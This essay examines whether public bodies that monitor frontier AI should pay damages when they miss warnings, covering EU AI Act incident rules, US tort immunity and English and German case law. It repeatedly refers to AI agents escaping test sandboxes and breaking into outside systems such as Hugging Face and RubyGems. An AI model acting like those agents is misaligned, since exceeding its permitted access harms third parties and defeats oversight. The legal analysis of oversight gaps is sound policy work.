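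The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to formal powers when these are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This is a defensible policy for a small office that depends on companies' cooperation. But if the office talks to a company for two months while a dangerous model keeps running, it can cite the published policy and the lack of a deadline in the Act to justify the delay.

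The AI Office has a few firm duties, mostly towards other public bodies. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach involving a system that the office supervises, it can ask the office to investigate. The office must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to act or giving its reasons for not acting. The Digital Omnibus also provides that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office is not guaranteed resources that the budget does not provide.

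Outsiders have limited rights to complain about general-purpose AI models. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a right to complain to the AI Office about it, and the Commission undertakes to examine their complaints, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The general public can complain about certain AI systems, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints that a company has broken the rules on models. If a runaway agent attacked a company's servers, the company could still write to the office, but it would have no formal right to complain about the underlying model unless it also built products on that model.

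### What counts as a serious incident

Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident with products in mind. Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
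- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 uses the same term for models, although its definition suits them poorly. A research model running in an internal test may not be part of any system on the market. Like California's provision on loss of control, the definition also requires that harm has already occurred, so agents can escape a sandbox without triggering a report.

The definition is also poorly suited to incidents involving many agents over several weeks. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident results from one system and one occurrence. They wrote in January about interactions between different systems, such as trading algorithms that trigger one another. A similar problem arose within a single company in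 the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, because none of the warning signs of May and June was a serious incident on its own.

The Commission has tried to fix some of this without changing the Act. In its guidelines, it interprets "serious incident" more broadly for models. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they meet their obligations, also uses a broader definition. Measure 9.3 of the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not a category in Article 3(49). These include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and the other kinds of harm within fifteen.

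The Hugging Face intrusion looks plainly reportable if the Code is applied. Without the Code, the best argument for reporting it would be serious harm to property, but it is doubtful whether having to rebuild servers and replace credentials amounts to that. This may be why commentators disagree. Herbosch considers the intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report.

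The Code's legal weight therefore matters, and it is fairly light. The Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, so either would find it awkward to deny that a cyberattack by its own model counts as a serious incident. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and a company that has not signed could argue that Article 3(49) should be read literally. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point, and no case on it has reached the Court.

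On a generous reading, the five-day limit could have produced an early warning. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its package server on 5 July. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Office could then have telephoned OpenAI, but it could not have compelled the company to do anything, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

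RubyGems is a harder case, because it turned new users away for several days, which might or might not make the attack a "serious" breach. The larger problem is that the five days run from when the company learns of its model's involvement. If OpenAI never noticed the attack in its logs, as Willison thought possible, the five days did not start until outside researchers traced the attack four months later. Such a rule rewards a company for not looking for incidents. Article 55 partly addresses this by requiring companies to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. A company that failed to notice its own agents attacking a public service for days has arguably not kept track.

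### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its new powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the safety and security of advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

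In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. Anthropic had by then disclosed three incidents of its own, in which its model Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. Claude was supposed to be working in a simulated environment, but a set-up error at a testing partner, Irregular, gave it access to the real internet. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since.

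As of early December, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Both companies have a serious defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped from tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded in October that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging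 Face.

That reading makes it easier to punish companies but does little to prevent harm. If the Act applied to OpenAI's agents only when they attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, the AI Office had no authority over what happened in May and June, and nobody could blame it for missing the signs. A better argument is that the Act covers at least some development, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*. It would make little sense to impose that duty and then exempt all development from it. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may make this argument and treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If it wins on that basis, it will find it harder to deny that it could have examined internal testing itself.

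If proceedings open in January, almost six months will have passed since OpenAI announced the intrusion. That is not slow for a regulator whose powers began only in August, but the Commission would have broken no deadline by waiting another year or never starting. Bloomberg notes that the probes could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump accuses the EU of targeting American firms. It would be hard to challenge an official who held back for that reason, because the relevant articles use the word "may", which makes action optional.

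### Britain, South Korea and China

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and has one of the strongest technical teams of any public body. Companies give it access to their models by agreement, and it cannot compel them to cooperate. No Act of Parliament appears to oblige it to test anything, receive incident reports or act on its findings, so a claimant would have no statutory duty to cite if the institute missed a dangerous capability.

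British law imposes duties to act on incident reports in a neighbouring field, cybersecurity. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, including many NHS hospitals, to report serious disruptions to a designated authority. In their original form, the regulations require the authority to assess what further action, if any, is needed and to share the report with the national cyber incident team as soon as reasonably practicable. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's records system, the hospital's report could trigger these duties, but an earlier warning from the agent's developer would not.

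South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister must draw up a national AI plan every three years and publish detailed rules on how developers must meet their safety obligations. The wording on enforcement is again permissive: the minister may investigate a suspected violation and may order a company to stop or correct it. The Act sets no deadline for responding to what developers submit.

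China has no statute devoted to frontier models, but an attack by an AI agent on a Chinese network would presumably fall under its cybersecurity rules, which give officials unusually precise duties. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report significant incidents to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours. That authority must report sufficiently serious incidents to the national authority within an hour of hearing about them. For critical infrastructure, the department in charge has half an hour. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires the authorities to investigate incidents, order operators to contain the damage, and warn the public if it is affected. Officials who neglect their duties face disciplinary action, but this does not compensate victims.

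## The case against making public monitors pay damages

None of the duties described so far, not even the EU's seven-day deadline, provides compensation for people hurt when an agency breaches it. Supporters of the first of the four views want to keep it that way. They would rely on voters, official inquiries and court orders to hold monitors to account, and leave victims to sue the developer. Their best arguments come from cases about aircraft inspectors, bank supervisors and the police. American, English and German law largely supports their position, though for rather different reasons.

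Suppose a monitor with thirty staff receives two hundred reports in a month. The staff first read the ten that look alarming. Another report looks routine and waits six weeks, but the AI agent it describes then disables a hospital's records system, and a patient dies. The judge sees that report without the others and knows that acting on it might have prevented the death, so the delay looks inexcusable. But the office had to leave some reports until last, and it was also working for the people affected by the other 199. If it had to pay damages whenever its ranking turned out wrong, it would in effect be paying for having too few staff, which was the legislature's decision.

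This is a good argument for protecting decisions about which reports to prioritize, but not for protecting an office that ranked no reports because nobody remembered to check the inbox. American courts have been trying to distinguish these two situations for more than seventy years.

### The discretionary function exception

The Federal Tort Claims Act makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the negligence occurred. Someone suing a federal AI monitor would therefore need an ordinary claim under state law that falls outside the Act's thirteen exceptions. Two of the lesser exceptions could matter. The Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so an Australian patient probably could not sue over a report that officials in Washington ignored. It also excludes claims of misrepresentation, which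 might bar a suit by Hugging Face if a federal agency had wrongly told the company that its systems were clean.

The exception that matters most is the first one in the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions*. It covers any claim based on performing, or failing to perform, "a discretionary function or duty", and applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". A claimant therefore cannot overcome it just by showing that an official used poor judgment.

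The Supreme Court decided how far the exception reached in a case about the Texas City disaster of April 1947, when two ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded in Texas and killed more than 560 people. The fertiliser came from a government programme to help feed occupied countries after the war, and contractors had made it to government specifications. A trial judge found negligence at almost every stage, from the adoption of the programme to the failure to police the loading of the ships. In *Dalehite et al. v. United States*, Justice Reed (1953) held for a four-to-three majority that the government owed nothing. The exception protected subordinates who carried out an official plan as well as the cabinet members who approved it. Even the bagging temperature was discretionary, because plant officers had considered lowering it and concluded that this would cost too much or slow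 production.

Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting from Reed's opinion, agreed that "it is not a tort for government to govern". But he thought the people in charge of the details had carried out a legitimate policy carelessly, and he saw no sign that anyone had weighed the risk of an explosion and decided to take it.

The closest precedent for AI monitoring concerns a fire on a Varig Airlines Boeing 707. The fire broke out in a lavatory in July 1973, while the plane was on its way to Paris, and killed 124 of the 135 people aboard. The airline and the passengers' families blamed the federal aviation agency, which had approved the 707's design in 1958. They said the lavatory's waste bin broke the agency's own rules on containing fires. The record contained no evidence that an inspector had ever looked at the bin. The agency had fewer than 400 engineers, while one manufacturer estimated that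 it would submit about 300,000 drawings and changes for a new wide-body aircraft. So the agency spot-checked manufacturers' work and relied on them to check the rest.

Chief Justice Burger (1984), writing for a unanimous court in *United States v. Varig Airlines*, held that the discretionary function exception barred the claims. He wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote air safety, "not to insure it". He reasoned that an agency deciding how closely to supervise private companies must weigh its aims against its staff and money, and that judges should not second-guess that decision in a damages suit. The exception also covered the inspectors, because the agency had told them to judge how far they could trust each manufacturer.

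A monitor that reads a sample of developers' logs and relies on developers to test their own models would be doing much the same thing. If a federal monitor had never looked at the logs of OpenAI's package server, a court following *Varig* would almost certainly dismiss a claim over that omission. Rice (1985), in a paper titled *United States v. Varig*, complained that the decision further confused the law on negligent inspections. The legislative history that Burger relied on is also more mixed than the result suggests. In 1942 a Justice Department witness told Congress that the exception would stop people suing over a regulator's abuse of its discretion, but that the government would still be liable for ordinary torts by a regulator's employees.

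In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the protection to day-to-day supervision. Federal regulators had pushed out the management of a Texas savings and loan association and recommended replacements. They then advised the new managers on consultants, lawsuits and bankruptcies, and mediated disputes over pay. The association turned out to be insolvent, and its former chairman, Thomas Gaubert, sued for $100 million. The Court rejected a lower court's view that regulators lost their protection once they moved from making policy to running the business. It reasoned that running a bank from day to day also involves choices that can rest on policy.

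Courts now ask two questions about the conduct that a claimant complains of, both of which the justices took from a 1988 case on polio vaccine, *Berkovitz v. United States*:

1. **Did the employee have a choice?** If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed a specific course of action and the employee did something else, the exception does not apply.
2. **Was it the kind of choice that social, economic or political policy could guide?** What the employee actually had in mind is irrelevant. If the rules left the employee a choice, courts presume that it rested on policy, and the claimant must allege facts that point the other way.

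The second question excludes some choices. The U.S. Supreme Court's example was a bank regulator who drives carelessly on official business and hits another car. He makes choices at the wheel, but they aren't based on regulatory policy. But claims about supervision itself have fared badly. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1994), for instance, relied on *Gaubert* to throw out a suit over the supervision of two more failed savings institutions.

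Most of what a federal AI monitor does would fall inside the exception. Under the FRONTIER bill the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue an emergency order, so declining to issue one would be a choice, plainly one about public policy. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review incident reports but sets no deadline, so the government would argue that deciding which reports to read first is also a choice, based on staffing.

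The exception protects only the federal government, but California has a similar immunity for its own officials' discretionary decisions. Its Government Code also protects public bodies that fail to inspect other people's property for safety hazards, though it is unclear whether a model counts as property for this purpose.

### Careless mistakes that courts treat as policy

The exception can protect even officials who made no policy choice. Before dawn on 18 October 2017, an FBI team broke into the wrong house near Atlanta, set off a stun grenade, dragged a man out of a closet and handcuffed him. The agent in charge blamed his personal GPS. The team had apparently missed both the street sign and the number on the mailbox. When the family sued, the lower courts dismissed their negligence claim because the agent had discretion over how he prepared for the raid.

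In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back on other grounds and observed that lower courts disagree about whether the exception covers careless police work. Justice Sonia Sotomayor doubted that Congress had meant to protect choices like this agent's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025). When the case returned to the appeals court, one of the judges said the court had published more than 60 decisions on the exception, "and they're all over the place" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

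In October 2026 that court ruled for the government again but let the family sue the agent personally, according to CBS News' *Appeals court allows Atlanta family to pursue FBI agent over mistaken raid*. The judges thought precedent bound them. All three urged the full court to reconsider it and to treat deliberate policy decisions differently from careless mistakes, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house raid, court rules*. The Cato Institute's *Martin v. United States Brief* supports a rehearing.

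Filing an urgent report under the wrong company's name might be a monitor's equivalent of raiding the wrong house. That mistake isn't a policy decision, but the federal appeals court in Atlanta, whose decisions bind federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, might still protect the government from a claim over it, while courts elsewhere might let the claim go ahead. Claimants can generally sue where they live, so two patients harmed by the same clerical error could get different rulings.

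The exception could be narrowed rather than abandoned. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Gaubert*, would have protected a choice only if the official's job included weighing policy. *Disarming the Discretionary Function Exception* (Harvey, 2026) proposes a similar limit for federal law enforcement and would also make the government prove that the exception applies. If courts applied this limit to AI monitors, the exception would still protect the office head's decisions about which reports to prioritize, but not a clerk's misfiling of a report.

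Reed worried in 1953 that the exception would be worthless if it did not extend to subordinates, but he meant subordinates who follow official directions. A clerk who misfiles a document is not following directions. This reform would therefore keep the persuasive part of the argument about priorities, while the present law in Atlanta goes well beyond what that part supports.

### Failing to stop somebody else

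Even if courts could perfectly separate policy choices from carelessness, opponents of liability would still object that the developer did the harm and the monitor merely failed to stop it. English judges rely mainly on this point. They have no special exception for policy choices like the American one, and they treat a public body like a private person, applying the ordinary rule on omissions.

*Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1988) applied this approach to a regulator. Depositors who lost money when a registered deposit-taking company failed argued that the commissioner supervising such companies should have known it was a fraud and struck it off. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal, rejected the claim. The commissioner could foresee that people might lose money, but he did not run the company and had no special relationship with potential future depositors.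 He could only close the company or let it carry on, and closing it might have ruined existing depositors. An official with the power to shut down an AI model would face a similar choice, because hospitals might depend on it.

*Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015) concerned Joanna Michael, who rang the emergency number to say that her former boyfriend had attacked her and was coming back to kill her. Her call reached a neighbouring police force, whose call handler passed it to South Wales Police without mentioning the threat to kill. South Wales Police gave the call a lower priority, and by the time officers arrived he had murdered her. The UK Supreme Court held by five to two that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence, though her family could pursue a separate claim under human rights law. Lord Toulson, for the majority, said that a state that sets up a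 protective service does not agree to compensate people when the service fails. A report about an AI agent could likewise lose its most important detail when one agency passes it to another.

*Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019) concerned a council that had housed a family, including a severely disabled boy, beside neighbours who harassed them for years. The Supreme Court accepted that a public body can owe a duty if it takes on responsibility for particular people who rely on it. But it held that the council had not done so merely by investigating and monitoring the children's situation, because the family could not be expected to rely on that as a service. A public AI monitor's work is mostly monitoring too, so the decision comes close to ruling out an ordinary negligence claim against it.

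The latest case leaves a little room for liability. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a driver who had skidded on black ice called the police and tried to warn other motorists. Officers put up a warning sign, cleared the debris, and took the sign away when they left. Soon afterwards another car skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's, killing him. The Supreme Court ruled for the police because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. But it accepted that they could have owed a duty if they had carelessly stopped someone else from helping and knew or should have known about that help. The first driver had stopped warning people once the police were dealing with the accident, but the claimant had not alleged facts showing that the police should have known about the driver's warnings.

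Suppose OpenAI offers to warn RubyGems about an attack, but an official says her agency will do it, and the agency forgets. RubyGems would then be worse off than if the official had never been involved.

The best reply to the English cases is that a public monitor, unlike an ordinary bystander, can keep others from acting and be the only one able to act. American states require developers to send the monitor reports and then keep those reports secret, so the next company to be attacked cannot learn of the danger and protect itself. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce would also be the only federal official who could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. English courts have not accepted that powers and exclusive knowledge are enough to create a duty, and they would probably reject the argument here too, but it is a strong argument about what the law ought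 to be.

### Whether taxpayers should insure developers' mistakes

Another objection is that taxpayers could end up paying for risks that developers took for profit. A developer that runs a risky test keeps the profit if it goes well. If the test goes badly and the developer is bankrupt, taxpayers could bear the whole loss because one official was slow to read a report. In *Michael*, Lord Toulson said that the one certain effect of liability would be its cost, which would come from the police budget, from the public or from both. A monitor that had to pay damages could likewise have less money for reading logs.

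Supporters of damages can reply that if the developer is bankrupt and the state pays nothing, the loss stays with the hospital patient's family, who did not choose the test and never shared in its profits. Opponents can answer that a compensation fund would be fairer, because it would pay every victim and not only those who could prove that an official had blundered. European law on bank supervision relies partly on a similar arrangement.

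Peter Paul and two other depositors lost money when a small German bank, BVH, went bankrupt in 1997. Germany had missed the deadline for introducing the deposit insurance that EU law required, and a German court awarded them about €20,000 each, the amount the insurance should have guaranteed. They also sought the rest of their money, arguing that the banking supervisor had been careless. German law makes the state pay when an official breaks a duty owed to the claimant, but the banking statute provided that the supervisor acted only in the public interest.

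In *Peter Paul* (Case C-222/02, 2004), the Court of Justice held that EU law allowed Germany to exclude liability to depositors for defective bank supervision. The EU's banking directives required states to supervise banks but gave depositors no personal right to adequate supervision. The Court also noted that supervisors must protect several interests, including the stability of the financial system.

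Germany kept the rule after a far bigger scandal, the collapse of the payments company Wirecard in June 2020. Wirecard had admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. In 2019, BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, had temporarily banned investors from taking new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists who had reported on the company. Courts in Frankfurt dismissed shareholders' claims against BaFin, and in January 2024 the Federal Court of Justice refused to let one of the shareholders appeal. It reasoned that BaFin acted only in the public interest and that the investor had not shown an abuse of office.

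Victims seeking damages over the conduct of the EU's AI Office would have to sue in the EU's own courts, because the office is part of the Commission. Those courts award damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals. Nearly all the office's powers over models are optional, so a claimant would struggle to find such a rule.

One part of the reasoning in *Peter Paul* does not fit AI well. The Court of Justice gave weight to the insurance that would repay depositors up to a limit, even if poor supervision had contributed to their loss. No similar scheme exists for people harmed by a frontier model. Governments sometimes pay after the event. In 1955 Congress passed a special law that paid the Texas City victims roughly $17 million on claims originally totaling $200 million. Britain paid about £120 million to investors in London Capital & Finance, a firm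 that failed in 2019 after poor supervision. But victims have no right to such payments. Anyone who opposes damages because taxpayers should not insure developers ought to support a fund that developers pay for. New York and Illinois already charge developers for the cost of oversight, so collecting the money would not be the main difficulty.

### What the threat of a lawsuit does to agencies and legislatures

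If missing a danger could cost an agency millions in damages and a false alarm would cost it nothing, its officials have a reason to raise a lot of false alarms. They might also avoid putting doubts in writing, or spend time documenting their decisions instead of reading the next report. The evidence that officials behave this way is mixed. In England, the House of Lords worried in 1988 that liability would make the police defensive, but Lord Toulson later said in *Michael* that the court had no way of judging the effect.

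There is better evidence that legislatures react to such rulings. In 1979 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that bank supervisors owed duties to individual depositors. Parliament responded in 1984 by adding the provision that the supervisor acted only in the public interest, which later defeated Peter Paul's claim. If an American court ruled that California's office must pay for breaking its duty to review reports, legislators could change "shall review" to "may review" with a one-sentence amendment, leaving the public with a weaker duty and still no damages.

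Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British financial regulators are not liable in damages for anything they do or fail to do in carrying out their functions, unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights law. Bad faith is very hard to prove. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, its liquidators and thousands of depositors accused the Bank of England of deliberate misconduct in supervising it, because an earlier statute barred claims for ordinary negligence. They abandoned the case in 2005, nearly two years into the trial.

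Jackson's dissent in *Dalehite* contains the classic reply, that a damages suit is "one of the law's most effective inducements" to take care. An agency that is immune from such suits has one less reason to read the incident reports it receives. Yet under the Federal Tort Claims Act, claimants sue the United States rather than the careless employee, and damages usually come from a central Treasury fund rather than the agency's budget. This weakens the inducement and, just as much, the argument that liability makes officials defensive.

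Jackson also noticed that once people could sue the government, its lawyers began to argue in court for lax standards of care, which counts against liability. The same could happen with AI if a victim sued a developer and its public monitor together. Both defendants would want the judge to find that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, so the government would be arguing on behalf of a company it was supposed to police.

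## The case for damages when a public body breaks a specific duty

Many people who want damages to be available accept that judges should leave an agency's priorities alone. But they argue that a legislature that tells an agency exactly what to do has already made the policy choice, so an official who fails to do it is simply careless. They say the same about an agency that takes on a task and lets other people depend on it. If a private alarm company promises to call the fire brigade and forgets, the owner of the burnt-out shop can sue. On this view, a public office that makes the same mistake should also be liable.

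A claimant who proves that a US agency broke a specific rule overcomes the discretionary function exception, but she must still show a duty of care under state law. The leading case on the exception involved a vaccine, and the one on duty of care involved a lighthouse.

### A polio vaccine licensed without its test data

On 10 May 1979 a two-month-old boy, Kevan Berkovitz, swallowed a dose of Orimune, Lederle Laboratories' oral polio vaccine. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family sued the US government over its decision to license Orimune in 1963 and its later approval of the lot his dose came from. An appeals court threw out the case because it considered both decisions wholly discretionary.

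In 1988 a unanimous Supreme Court reinstated the family's suit, rejecting the government's argument that the exception covered everything a regulator does in running its programme. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Congress had protected "discretionary" functions, not "regulatory" ones. Federal rules required the agency to receive certain test data from the manufacturer before issuing a licence. If it had issued the licence without the data, as the family alleged, it had made no choice that the exception could protect.

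The family also said that the vaccine fell short of the safety standards. Marshall wrote that they could sue if officials had licensed it without checking, or had checked, found that it failed and licensed it anyway. If officials had checked and wrongly concluded that it passed, the family's right to sue depended on whether applying the standards involved policy judgment, which Marshall left to the trial judge. An agency is therefore more exposed to liability when it skips a required step than when it makes a mistake in carrying it out.

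The rules on releasing individual lots allowed officials to test any lot and block a bad one, but did not require them to. But the family alleged that the agency had its own policy of testing every lot and blocking any that failed, and that staff had knowingly released a lot that failed. The Court held that if the policy existed and left staff no room for judgment, the exception did not protect them when they broke it.

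*Berkovitz* decided only that the case could continue. In later litigation over the same vaccine, *In Re Sabin Oral Polio Vaccine Prod. Liability Lit*, Judge J. Frederick Motz (1991) held the government liable after a trial, finding that the agency had broken two of its regulations. One required every lot to be no more damaging to monkeys' nervous systems than a reference strain of type 1 polio. Officials had known since the early 1960s that type 3 vaccine was more damaging than the reference strain. They considered amending the regulation but feared that this would interrupt vaccination or frighten parents, so they adopted a statistical table that made the test easier to pass. The other regulation allowed no more than five rounds of growth in tissue culture from the original strain, but the agency approved vaccine that had gone through six.

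Motz did not fault the officials' medical judgment. He thought they were extraordinarily able, and he saw the irony in finding negligence in "perhaps the most successful public health program in history". But the public had implicitly accepted the vaccine's risks on the terms set out in the regulations. Officials who thought those terms were out of date had to get them changed rather than ignore them.

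The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld damages for two fathers who had caught polio from their newly vaccinated babies, among the claimants in *In Re Sabin Oral Polio Vaccine Products Liability Litigation* (1993). The government had argued that a different decision would not have helped because no safer vaccine was available. The judges answered that if the agency had obeyed its regulations, the vaccine that infected these men would never have been on the market.

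A breach did not always lead to damages. Motz rejected a claim over an unauthorised change in testing methods because the new tests gave better information than the prescribed ones. In *US v SLU*, a later case over Orimune, the Fourth Circuit reversed a ruling that the government had to contribute to a judgment against Saint Louis University. Still, lawsuits seem to have had some effect on the agency. It dropped its statistical table in 1973, after a judge criticised the table in *Griffin v. United States* (E.D. Pa. 1972), a suit by a woman paralysed by another company's polio vaccine.

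### The unlit lighthouse

On 1 October 1951 the tug *Navajo* ran aground on Chandeleur Island, off Louisiana, and seawater did $62,659.70 of damage to the fertiliser on the barge it was towing. The tug's owners blamed the Coast Guard, whose lighthouse on the island had gone dark. They said that a petty officer had inspected the light on 7 September without properly examining some outdoor connections, and that nobody had checked it since or warned ships it was out.

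The government conceded that the discretionary function exception did not apply, but argued that running lighthouses was a "uniquely governmental" job, so a court had no private person's liability to use as a model. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for a five-to-four majority in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), rejected this argument. He imagined the petty officer running over a pedestrian on his way to the lighthouse, tripping over a wire inside and injuring someone, and then forgetting to check the connection. Frankfurter saw no rational ground for letting some of the victims sue and not others. The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but once it chose to and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, to discover any failure, and to either repair the light or warn people.

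Justice Reed, who had written the majority opinion in *Dalehite* two years earlier, dissented. He noted that the Coast Guard had listed the light as "unwatched", which makes the sailors' reliance on it look less reasonable. He also noted that nobody else could put up a navigation light without the Coast Guard's permission. That restriction arguably supports the majority's position, since an agency that keeps others from doing a job has more reason to do it properly.

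The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, set out the general principle in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which many state courts follow. Section 323 deals with someone who takes on a service to protect the person who is later hurt. Section 324A extends this to third parties. It applies when someone takes on a service for another, should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it, and performs it carelessly. He is liable for the third person's physical harm if:

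- (a) his carelessness increased the risk of that harm;
- (b) he had taken over a duty that the other owed to the third person; or
- (c) the harm occurred because the other, or the third person, relied on him.

Suppose a factory hires an engineer to inspect its boiler, and he approves it without opening it. The boiler explodes and injures a worker. She can sue him even though she never hired him, because he took over the factory's job of checking the boiler, and the factory relied on him and stopped checking it itself.

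Claimants use section 324A against governments that inspect or monitor, but it fits those governments less well. A regulator normally adds its own checks to a company's duty of safety and does not take over that duty. Reliance requires somebody to have behaved differently because of the agency's work, and most people have never heard of the agency. Courts also disagree about what it means to increase a risk. In *Patentas v. United States* (1982), which concerned an oil tanker that exploded in Philadelphia, the federal appeals court looked for some change for the worse, and it was not enough that better work by the Coast Guard might have reduced the danger. By that standard, an inspector who never visits has not increased any risk. The section also covers only physical harm to people or things, which would exclude most of Hugging Face's losses.

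### Three mass shootings and the information that went missing

The American cases closest to a mishandled incident report arose from mass shootings in Texas, Florida and South Carolina. In each, part of the federal government had, or could easily have obtained, information about the gunman but failed to get it to the people who could have stopped him.

On 5 November 2017, Devin Kelley killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Five years earlier, an Air Force court-martial had convicted him of assaulting his wife and stepson, a conviction that barred him from buying guns. Federal law required the Air Force to report such records to the FBI at least quarterly, and a Defense Department instruction gave investigators fifteen days after the proceedings ended to submit the outcome. In *Holcombe v. United States* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas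 found that the Air Force had failed to report Kelley despite several opportunities. He bought guns four times between December 2014 and October 2017 and passed the background check every time.

The families' simplest argument was that breaking the reporting statute was negligence in itself. Judge Xavier Rodriguez rejected it because Texas law imposes no similar duty on private people, who generally need not protect anyone from a stranger's crimes. He also dismissed a claim about poor training, citing the discretionary function exception.

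The families won on the principle behind *Indian Towing*, because the government had taken on the task of running background checks and had done its part carelessly. The statute and the instructions were still useful as evidence of what the government had taken on and how much care the task required. The Air Force's 2015 promise to fix its reporting, made after an inspector general criticised it, was also useful evidence. The families did not have to show that they had relied on the background checks, only that the Air Force's failure had increased the risk. That test is much more generous than the one in *Patentas*.

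Judge Rodriguez held the government 60% responsible, a larger share than he gave the gunman, Kelley. He reasoned that nobody, even Kelley's parents and partners, "knew as much as the United States" about the violence Kelley was capable of (Insurance Journal, 2021). In February 2022 he awarded more than $230 million in damages, according to The Texas Tribune's *Air Force ordered to pay $230 million to Sutherland Springs shooting survivors* (2022). Timothy Lytton, a law professor who studies gun litigation, told Texas Public Radio (2021) that the case's theory of negligence was "relatively uncomplicated".

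The 60% finding was open to challenge, and the government appealed. In April 2023 it agreed in principle to pay $144.5 million to more than 75 claimants, which would end the appeals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Reaches Multimillion Dollar Civil Settlement in Principle in Sutherland Springs*. *Holcombe* therefore remains one trial judge's reasoning, which no other court has to follow.

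In the Florida case, someone close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's tip line on 5 January 2018 to say that he had guns and wanted to kill people. The caller feared he would "slip into a school and start shooting the place up", according to ClickOrlando's *Florida massacre families to get $127.5 million for FBI's inaction* (2022). ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter* reproduces a statement in which the FBI accepted that, under its protocols, staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to the Miami office. The Miami office never received the tip. On 14 February Cruz killed 17 people at his former school in Parkland.

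The FBI's tip line took an average of 2,101 calls a day in 2017, according to MPR News' *FBI says it failed to investigate tip on Florida suspect* (2018), so the FBI could have blamed its workload as plausibly as any AI monitor could. But it already had protocols for ranking calls, which put a call like this one near the top, and the staff did not follow them. The government settled 40 cases for $127.5 million in March 2022 without admitting fault, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Civil Settlement in Cases Arising from 2018 School Shooting*.

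On 17 June 2015, Dylann Roof killed nine people at a Bible study in a church in Charleston, South Carolina. A drug arrest the previous winter should have stopped him from buying his pistol in April. The FBI examiner who ran his background check saw the arrest, but the record named the wrong police force. When she contacted that force, it told her to try the police in Columbia. She consulted a contact list for the wrong county, tried West Columbia instead, and gave up when the police there had no record of the arrest. Federal law lets a dealer complete a sale if the FBI gives no answer within three business days, so the dealer sold Roof the pistol.

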